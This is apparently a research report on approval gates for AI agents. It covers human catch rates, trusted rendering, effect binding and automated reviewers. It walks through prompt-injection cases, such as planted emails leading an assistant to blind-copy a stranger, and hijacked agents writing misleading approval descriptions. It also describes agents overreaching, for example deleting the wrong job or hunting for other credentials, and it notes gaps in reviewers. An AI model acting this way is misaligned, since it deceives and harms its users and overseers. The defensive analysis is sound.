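The link check tests whether an address was public before the conversation began, because such an address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. According to OpenAI, the application automatically loads addresses that are already in an independent index of the public web. For any other address, the agent looks for an alternative or the user gets a warning. The application therefore doesn't need to recognise private data, which an attacker could disguise.

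When Safe Url finds a problem, the application either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the check to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in its research tool. The model refuses most of the data theft attempts OpenAI knows about, so the check rarely triggers.

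The check rarely interrupts users because most links they want are already public. It will sometimes flag a legitimate link, such as a private sharing link or a link to a newly created page. It also doesn't evaluate page content, so a page that loads automatically can still contain an injection.

### Interruptions and lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on approvals. The first is the total number of approval requests in the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of all tasks that it completes with no more than *k* requests each. When *k* = 0, this is the share of tasks the agent could finish with nobody available to answer requests.

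They compared four designs on AgentDojo. These are the averages over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Design | When it asks | Requests | Tasks finished without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | When an action breaks a data rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | The same, with untrusted text hidden in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
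| Prudentia | The same, with planning around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

Adding labels to the basic agent, which has an ordinary code gate, cut confirmation requests by a third with no loss in task completion, and hiding untrusted text cut them much further. With o3-mini, Prudentia made only slightly fewer requests than FIDES but completed more tasks without confirmation. With o4-mini, the difference in requests was larger (19.2 for Prudentia against 36.8 for FIDES), although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

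The last column matters most for an agent that works overnight. If nobody could answer confirmation requests, the basic agent would finish about a quarter of its tasks and Prudentia would finish nearly three fifths. Some of the remaining tasks would have failed anyway because the model couldn't do them.

Earlier studies found that strict data rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair, because the protected agents had to stop whenever a rule blocked them, while the unprotected agents could act as if a person had approved every action. Developers who already ask for approval before every consequential action could drop many of those requests if they adopted data rules.

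On the simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. But these tasks suited Prudentia unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. Paying a bill from an email is harder, because the agent has to use text a stranger wrote.

The results may look better than they would in practice because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the requests counted during harmless tasks and reject any harmful action they were asked about. The security guarantee also depends on correct labels and trustworthy tools. If a developer marks a shared folder as trusted and strangers can add files to it, the protection fails without warning. The models tested were much older than those now in use. Newer models may plan better around the rules,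 but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

There is no comparable figure for how often model-triggered gates interrupt users. With a good model, they could interrupt less often than the other two kinds of gate, because the model can recognise when the user has already given clear instructions. It can also notice problems that no rule covers.

Data rules don't catch ordinary mistakes. If the user asks the assistant to email Sam and it picks the wrong Sam from the address book, the email goes out because all the data is trusted. One of Operator's five serious errors was an email to the wrong person. Kolluri and colleagues say that data rules can replace approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's errors.

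A developer could therefore combine the triggers in the mailbox assistant. Data rules could handle most actions, with a fixed gate for large payments and for emails to people the user has never written to. The model could still ask when an instruction is unclear, because the data rules and the fixed gate would still apply if it failed to ask.

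## Whether people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

A confirmation gate stops a harmful action only if the person who sees the request refuses it. Designers have tended to assume that people will. OpenAI's estimate of how much confirmations helped Operator holds only if users catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about. Several research teams have measured how often people refuse harmful actions, and none found an average close to 98%. In the largest controlled experiment, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

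### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes that experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission requests. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

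The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. None of their own files were at risk, and someone paid to do a coding task has little reason to study a command that can only damage a test machine. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try to do well, which should have raised the refusal rate. We can't tell from the study how far these effects cancelled out.

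Planting only one command per person kept the testers from growing suspicious, but it means the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random, so testers who got through 50 requests before seeing it may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Fatigue may therefore not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that automated review would become Claude Code's default. It didn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones. Without the refusal rate for harmless commands, it's hard to tell how many of the 143 refusals came from people who recognised the danger. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, a 17% refusal rate for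 dangerous ones would mean that some testers spotted the danger, while 5% would be little better than refusing at random.

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions with automated review. The users who approved actions by hand let harmful ones through even though their own work was at stake. But users chose how to run the agent, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are much riskier than ordinary ones.

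### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in a one-week sample of command-line sessions with Amazon's coding tool, 15.8% of tool calls led to a permission request, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

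Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer could have approval rates this high. These approval rates therefore don't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user will usually miss all 10 harmful ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many each user refuses.

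Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent proposes. However, a plan gives people more to object to. A user may want a different approach to the whole job, whereas few people care whether the agent lists the files in a folder. The comparison is therefore good evidence that users read plans, but weaker evidence that they approve commands without reading them.

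### Older research on warnings

Security researchers knew about approval fatigue long before AI agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt that covered 25.4 million browser warnings. Chrome users in the study clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about SSL, which secures connections to websites. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in which attention to a warning started to fade after two or three exposures.

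Research on app permissions and consent forms had similar results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. The same literature shows that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it, so the 70.2% figure doesn't carry over directly to agents.

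Agent requests can be hard to judge because, as Hossain and colleagues note, the information that makes an action harmful may be in earlier steps rather than in the request itself.

### When users turn the requests off

Many people set their agents to run some or all actions without asking for approval. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and the comparable figure for Kiro was 13.4%.

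Some of these users may work in disposable environments where a mistake does little harm. The bypass figures are still stronger evidence against frequent requests than the approval rates are, because a confirmation gate can't catch harmful actions once the user has switched it off.

Accounts of real damage also often involve approval gates that had been switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and leaked passwords. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

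Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31, with slight overlap, the user wasn't told what the command would do to their files. One uninformative request was to run a project's setup script. This looks routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained, so reading the request more carefully would not have helped.

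In about three quarters of the 105 cases, then, the problem was that nobody reviewed the action. The reports can't show how often people catch harmful actions, because a refused command does no damage and seldom leads to a report. They do suggest that people recognise harm more easily after it has happened. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, although this figure is probably too high because people can't report damage they never discover. Even so, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that the user could not recover.

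*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, so people report taking more care where a mistake would do more harm.

Developers who reviewed code carefully or knew about the risks didn't clearly check agents' actions more closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear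 about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on people's own accounts, so it can't show how many harmful actions they approved. It suggests that telling users about the dangers won't be enough to make a confirmation gate work.

Some users keep supervising an agent after they stop approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupted it more often. Interrupting works well when an agent spends half an hour on the wrong approach, but it can't stop an email that is sent in under a second.

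### Noticing that an agent is compromised

People are poor at noticing when a hijacked agent does harm through work that looks normal, rather than through a command that looks dangerous. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine scenarios in a realistic simulated workspace. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email led the agent to send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

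Participants given only a general notice at the start noticed something in 8.6% of cases, even counting "unsure" answers. A reminder beside each of the agent's replies raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper's group sizes are inconsistent (about 100 people each in the text, but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables), so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rates.

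The alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% on a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% on the email task. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

This experiment measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have refused a specific action. An employee who misses a biased ranking may still refuse to email the company's payroll to a stranger. The results apply most directly to attacks that never trigger a confirmation gate, or that trigger one with a harmless-looking request.

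People also miss an agent's unintentional mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web and displays its steps. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

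In the final study, 12 new participants judged whether finished tasks were correct, half of the time with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But they judged only 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% on the old display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Guessing would have been right half the time. The participants also had a browser and several minutes for each task, while someone answering a permission request in the middle of other work has much less time and information.

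People can miss problems even when they make an effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An application therefore can't assume that a user who clicks through the details, or who feels sure, has checked the right thing.

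### Weak control, or too many requests?

One reading of this evidence is that human confirmation is a weak control and developers should rely on other safeguards wherever possible. A more hopeful reading is that people do badly because applications ask too often about things that don't matter, and would do well if requests were rare and the stakes obvious.

Three further experiments help to separate these. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which were malicious. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional request approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions, while a group that saw a much fuller display approved 24.2%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.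 One group had to approve or deny every action. Another saw only ten actions selected by a model, including all seven that overreached. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected results from over 40,000 rounds of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

| Experiment | What people were doing | Share of requests that were harmful | Share of harmful requests caught |
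|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with requests along the way | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional request | Reviewing requests | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action | Supervising an agent | 39% | 59.6% |
| Yan, selected actions | Supervising an agent | 70% | 53.9% |
| Wauters | Playing a game about spotting threats | About 34% | About 66% |

People caught a much higher share of harmful requests when reviewing was their whole job and at least a third of the requests were harmful. These conditions plausibly explain the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Ordinary use is more like Anthropic's experiment, though harmful requests are probably much rarer still. The higher rates in the table therefore probably overstate how well a confirmation gate will work in a product.

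In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which is the best evidence that fewer requests would help. But the benefit would be limited, because even early on people approved about five dangerous commands in six. Yan tested the idea more directly by cutting the requests from 18 to ten, and the catch rate did not rise. The test may have missed an effect, though, because even 18 requests may not be enough to tire anyone, since people who approved everything spent under two and a half minutes deciding.

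The evidence that people pay attention to consequences is stronger. Among people asked to approve every action, only 21% let Yan's agent post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many may have wanted that call, though nobody had requested it. Excluding it, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. In Wauters' game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, compared with a third of all threats. The commands in Anthropic's test were also clearly dangerous, yet most testers approved them. Making the danger obvious seems to help much more when people are already looking for threats than when they are busy with something else.

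None of these experiments tested a gate that interrupts users rarely and only about something important to them, such as one that asks twice a month about a payment from their own bank account. Such a gate could do much better than 13.6%, but nobody has shown that it does. Anthropic leaves some room for this possibility by still advising users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its automated reviewer did far better than its testers.

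A confirmation gate that catches few mistakes can still be worth having where mistakes are expensive. The earlier estimate that a request saves $1.60 per payment assumed that users catch 80% of the mailbox assistant's wrong payments. At the overall catch rate of 13.6% that Anthropic found, a request would save about 27 cents, which is more than the 10 cents of the user's time it takes. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found after 50 requests, it would save 10 cents and break even. If the developer also asks users to approve every search and archived newsletter, they could end up catching so few wrong payments that the payment gate is no longer worth the interruption.

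## What an approval request should show

Even a user who reads every word can't refuse a harmful action if the request doesn't reveal it. Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to email their accountant, Dana, the total of this year's electricity bills, and adds that the bills themselves should stay private. An instruction planted in one of the emails leads the assistant to attach copies of the bills and blind-copy a stranger. The application then displays this request:

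> The assistant wants to email Dana your electricity total for the year. [Allow] [Always allow]

This matches what the user asked for, so a careful user would approve it. But the assistant wrote the description and left the stranger out of it. Nothing ties the approval to the particular email that goes out, and the user can't tell that the assistant copied the bills several steps earlier. In 2026, researchers published remedies for all of these flaws.

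### Who writes the request

Many applications show the agent's own description of what it is about to do, and a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models on a case in which a user wanted a report emailed to their boss and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a request that ordinary code had written from the email itself, with both recipients in the title.

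This remedy is called trusted rendering. The application writes the request from the tool call that is waiting to run, and puts any explanation from the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted. The agent still chooses the values in the tool call, so it can try to make the request confusing. Kodathala and colleagues therefore propose several rules for the code that writes it:

- List every recipient, account, file and web address in the title.
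- Reveal invisible characters, and warn the user about values too long to fit on the screen.
- Keep names chosen by the agent apart from the application's own labels, because the agent could choose a name that looks like a label.
- Never produce the same request for two different actions.

Existing software breaks the last rule. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool show the user a question in a form. In Kodathala and colleagues' test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical forms. The standard already directs developers to use a different method for sensitive questions.

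Browser agents have a similar problem, because whoever controls a web page also writes the labels on its buttons. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit. The browser displays them in its own interface, which the page can't alter, and checks the action again just before it runs. In the tests, a program stood in for the user. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this safeguard, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents using the safeguard completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

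### Making an approval valid for one action

A truthful request doesn't protect the user if a different action runs after they click. This can happen when an approval covers a whole session, or when the application rereads the action's details after the pause. Kodathala and colleagues checked popular toolkits for building agents for this flaw. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test, four allowed the action to change after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps with careful code if they know about them.

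Payment regulators dealt with a similar problem years ago. European rules require the code that a customer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Effect binding extends this to every detail of a tool call. In Kodathala and colleagues' version, a gateway on a separate computer, out of the agent's reach, controls the tools:

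1. The agent requests a tool call, and the gateway converts it into a standard record, Δ, of the tool, its arguments and everyone affected.
2. The gateway computes a fingerprint, *h* = SHA-256(Δ), which changes if any detail of the record changes.
3. The gateway writes the request from Δ and displays it on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing *h* and a number that is never used again.
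4. The gateway runs the stored Δ once. If the agent sends back different arguments, the gateway rejects them.

Four attacks that act after approval, such as changing the arguments or reusing an old approval, succeeded every time in tests where the approval covered only a run or session. All four failed against the full design.

Even the exact text of a computer command may not show what it will do. Zhong and colleagues' setup script is one example, and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another because each project defines what the command does. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox with no internet access, then reports which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. If the approver refuses,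 Caper restores the earlier state.

In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside projects' own tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. The approver was a language model, so the result doesn't show how well people would use these reports. Caper also can't try out sending an email in this way, because an email can't be recalled once it leaves the sandbox.

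### How much a truthful request helps

Kodathala and colleagues compared nine approval arrangements, ranging from no approval to the full gateway. The table covers the six they tested with an agent that falsely described its actions, using 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. Two programs played the approver. One compared what it was shown with the user's task, while the other took the agent's description as true whenever one was on the screen.

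| Design | Attack success, comparing approver | Attack success, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| Request written by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code that names no action | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full request on the agent's computer | 3% | 54% |
| Full request on the user's phone | 3% | 54% |
| Full request on the phone, without the agent's explanation | 3% | 5% |

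The full request made a large difference, but only to the approver that read it instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Developers should therefore leave the explanation out or hide it until the user asks. The remaining 3% came from actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as loading a web page.

Moving the request to a phone didn't help in these tests, because the attacker never controlled the computer's display. The mailbox assistant's developer could reasonably show requests in the application's own window, provided the agent can't write there. A phone is useful if an attacker might take over the computer, or if someone may later need signed proof of the approval.

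Kodathala and colleagues also gave language models 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions to review. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the full requests. They refused none of the harmless actions when they saw the descriptions, but 16% when they saw the full requests. In most of those refusals, the models objected to placeholder text used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

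None of these approvers was a person, and the comparing program was more careful than any person could be. Kodathala and colleagues warn that their results don't indicate how often people would catch the attacks. In Yan's experiment, every request named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, yet people who reviewed every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Making requests truthful also doesn't stop an agent from sending one after another until the user gives in. That tactic worked 45% to 60% of the time on a simulated, imperfect approver, even with limits on the number of requests.

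### Showing what the steps add up to

An approval request can describe the next action accurately without showing why it is harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The user can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

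Hossain and colleagues' application keeps its own record of every tool call and tracks which sources went into each file, much as information-flow control does. It then builds a request that follows four principles:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It gives the exact tool, file and recipient from the application's record.
- It states the combined result of the steps in one place, such as that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
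- It links each claim to the steps that support it, and marks any missing evidence as missing.

The user has to compare the action's result with their own restriction to decide whether the action breaks it, because the request doesn't include that judgment.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of request. The most important comparison is between the last two rows, because those two kinds of request contained the same facts.

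| Request | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

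Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues stress that they had too few participants to be sure. After adjustment, the difference in harmful approvals between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The gain in comprehension was also uncertain. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either kind of request.

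The fuller requests took about twice as long to answer as the short one, but the extra time could still be worthwhile for the mailbox assistant's payments. Under the earlier assumptions (1% of payments wrong, $200 lost on each wrong payment, and a cent for each second of the user's time), the short request would save about 74 cents per payment and the consequence request about $1.18. Both savings would probably be smaller in everyday use. For small purchases, neither request would be worth the time.

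A statement of consequences can also be wrong. In a separate test without people, the monitor that tracks these consequences detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A user could easily trust a confident summary that omits the harm, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice such errors. An application can block detected violations without asking anyone. This cut the number of harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one test agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

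### What "always allow" covers

An approval can apply once, until the end of a session, or permanently. The longer it lasts, the more actions it covers that the user hasn't seen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who clicks "Always allow" when an agent wants to email a financial report. Many applications will then let the agent email any file to anyone.

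ConLeash offers narrower choices than an unlimited "always allow", such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient, and asks again if the agent goes beyond that. In a study, 16 participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the usual unlimited kind. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three said they read requests carefully.

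The researchers also examined 50 work sessions from six developers. They counted 291 tool calls that, by their own definition, went beyond what the developer had first approved. An unlimited "always allow" would have let all of them through, while ConLeash flagged 278.

Even a permission limited to similar actions can increase the harm from one careless click. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that accepts 30% of requests without reading them. An attack that redirected an email to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time when each email needed its own approval, and 70% of the time when the approver could also allow similar emails. But with a more attentive simulated approver, the same option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero.

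OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. When a user adds a command to the allowed list, Codex saves a rule and skips the request in future. It may also suggest a rule covering every command with the same opening words, and OpenAI tells users to review these suggestions carefully. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything.

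Users may also expect a setting to do something that the product doesn't enforce. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

| Product | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
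| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | Old sessions kept the access, and the app had no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve each action | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approve actions or turn on automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in the session |

Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude chatbot's behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked every time. Users could infer from a notice in Cowork that starting a new task would end the agent's access, but the access still worked for anyone who reopened the old session. The academic proposals were often worse in this respect, and only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw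 a permission.

Asking users to write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, postponing most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

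### A better request for the same email

With these remedies, the mailbox application could replace its one-line request with the following.

| Line in the request | What it lets the user notice |
|---|---|
| You asked: "Send Dana the total of this year's electricity bills. Don't send the bills." | The restriction that the email has to meet |
| Send one email to two people: Dana Wells, and J. Archer by blind copy. You have never written to J. Archer. | The stranger |
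| Attachment: electricity.csv, 12 rows. | More data than a single total |
| The attachment contains account numbers copied from 12 bills. Both people would receive it. [See the bills] | The result that the user ruled out |
| You can't take this email back after it is sent. | The need to decide now |
| [Don't send] [Send this email once] | An approval that covers nothing else |

The original request shows the user only that the assistant is working on the right task. The new one shows the stranger and the copied bills separately, so the user could catch the copied bills even if the assistant had written only to Dana. The application should also show each address in full, since anyone can choose a familiar display name.

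The line about taking the email back is there because software practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether they could undo an action. They also wanted to know whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The application can help with this by saving the request along with the email it sent.

Writing the line about account numbers takes the most work, because the application has to track what the assistant read before it made the file. A simpler application could show the first few rows of the attachment instead. The user would then see the account numbers, but would have to work out that they came from the bills.

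## Letting a second model approve actions

Even a clear approval request does little good if nobody reads it or the person approves it out of habit. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Anthropic's Claude Code includes one in auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. Both companies have published error rates, and outside researchers have tested auto mode.

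### How auto mode sorts actions

Most of the agent's routine actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic describes three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading or searching files, and any command that matches a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run any code, because the reviewer would then never receive the most dangerous commands.
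2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. Developers usually keep projects under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect the edits later and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and work that the agent hands to helper agents.

The reviewer's instructions list what to trust, what to block and what to allow as an exception. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project's own repository. More than 20 rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, turning off logging and changing shared systems. The instructions also require the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to assess the script.

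Many of the cases Anthropic designed the reviewer for involve no attacker. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch honest mistakes and this kind of overreach, but blocking an action also stops a hijacked agent from taking it.

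The second step leaves a gap, because an agent can often edit a file to achieve what it would otherwise do with a command. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were project edits that no model reviewed, so every unsafe edit among them went through. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists some exceptions. Project edits still go to the reviewer if they change the repository's internal records or files that control the shell or the agent itself.

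The first step has a smaller gap. A narrow rule can match the start of a command and let through a destructive ending the user didn't foresee. Anthropic provides a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, which closes this gap but makes the agent wait more often.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The application removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools.

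Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its actions, for example by claiming that the user has already approved them. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to. The reviewer never receives the file, so the file can't hijack it. It sees only the attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which is reason enough to refuse.

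Anthropic also tried adding the prose and the tool results to the reviewer's input, but the reviewer then did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback of this design is that the reviewer often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent deletes a job by its number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. This missing information would matter more in the mailbox assistant. The reviewer would receive the user's request to pay the electricity bill and the proposed payment to an account, but not the email that supplied the account number. It would have no evidence of whether the number came from the real invoice or the thief's, so the application would still need to compare the account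 with a list of known billers.

Developers can restore some of the missing information. Claude Code lets them attach a note to a tool's result for the reviewer to read. Before any command that would discard unsaved work, it also checks whether there is any and reports the result to the reviewer. The reviewer now also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that can be part of the repository. A user who opens a stranger's repository should read that file first, since both the agent and the reviewer receive it.

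### A quick check and a slower one

The review has two stages. In the first, the model follows an instruction to block if in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Most actions pass this stage, so they are delayed only briefly. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason before deciding. Because only the final instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

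Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| Test | Number of actions | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

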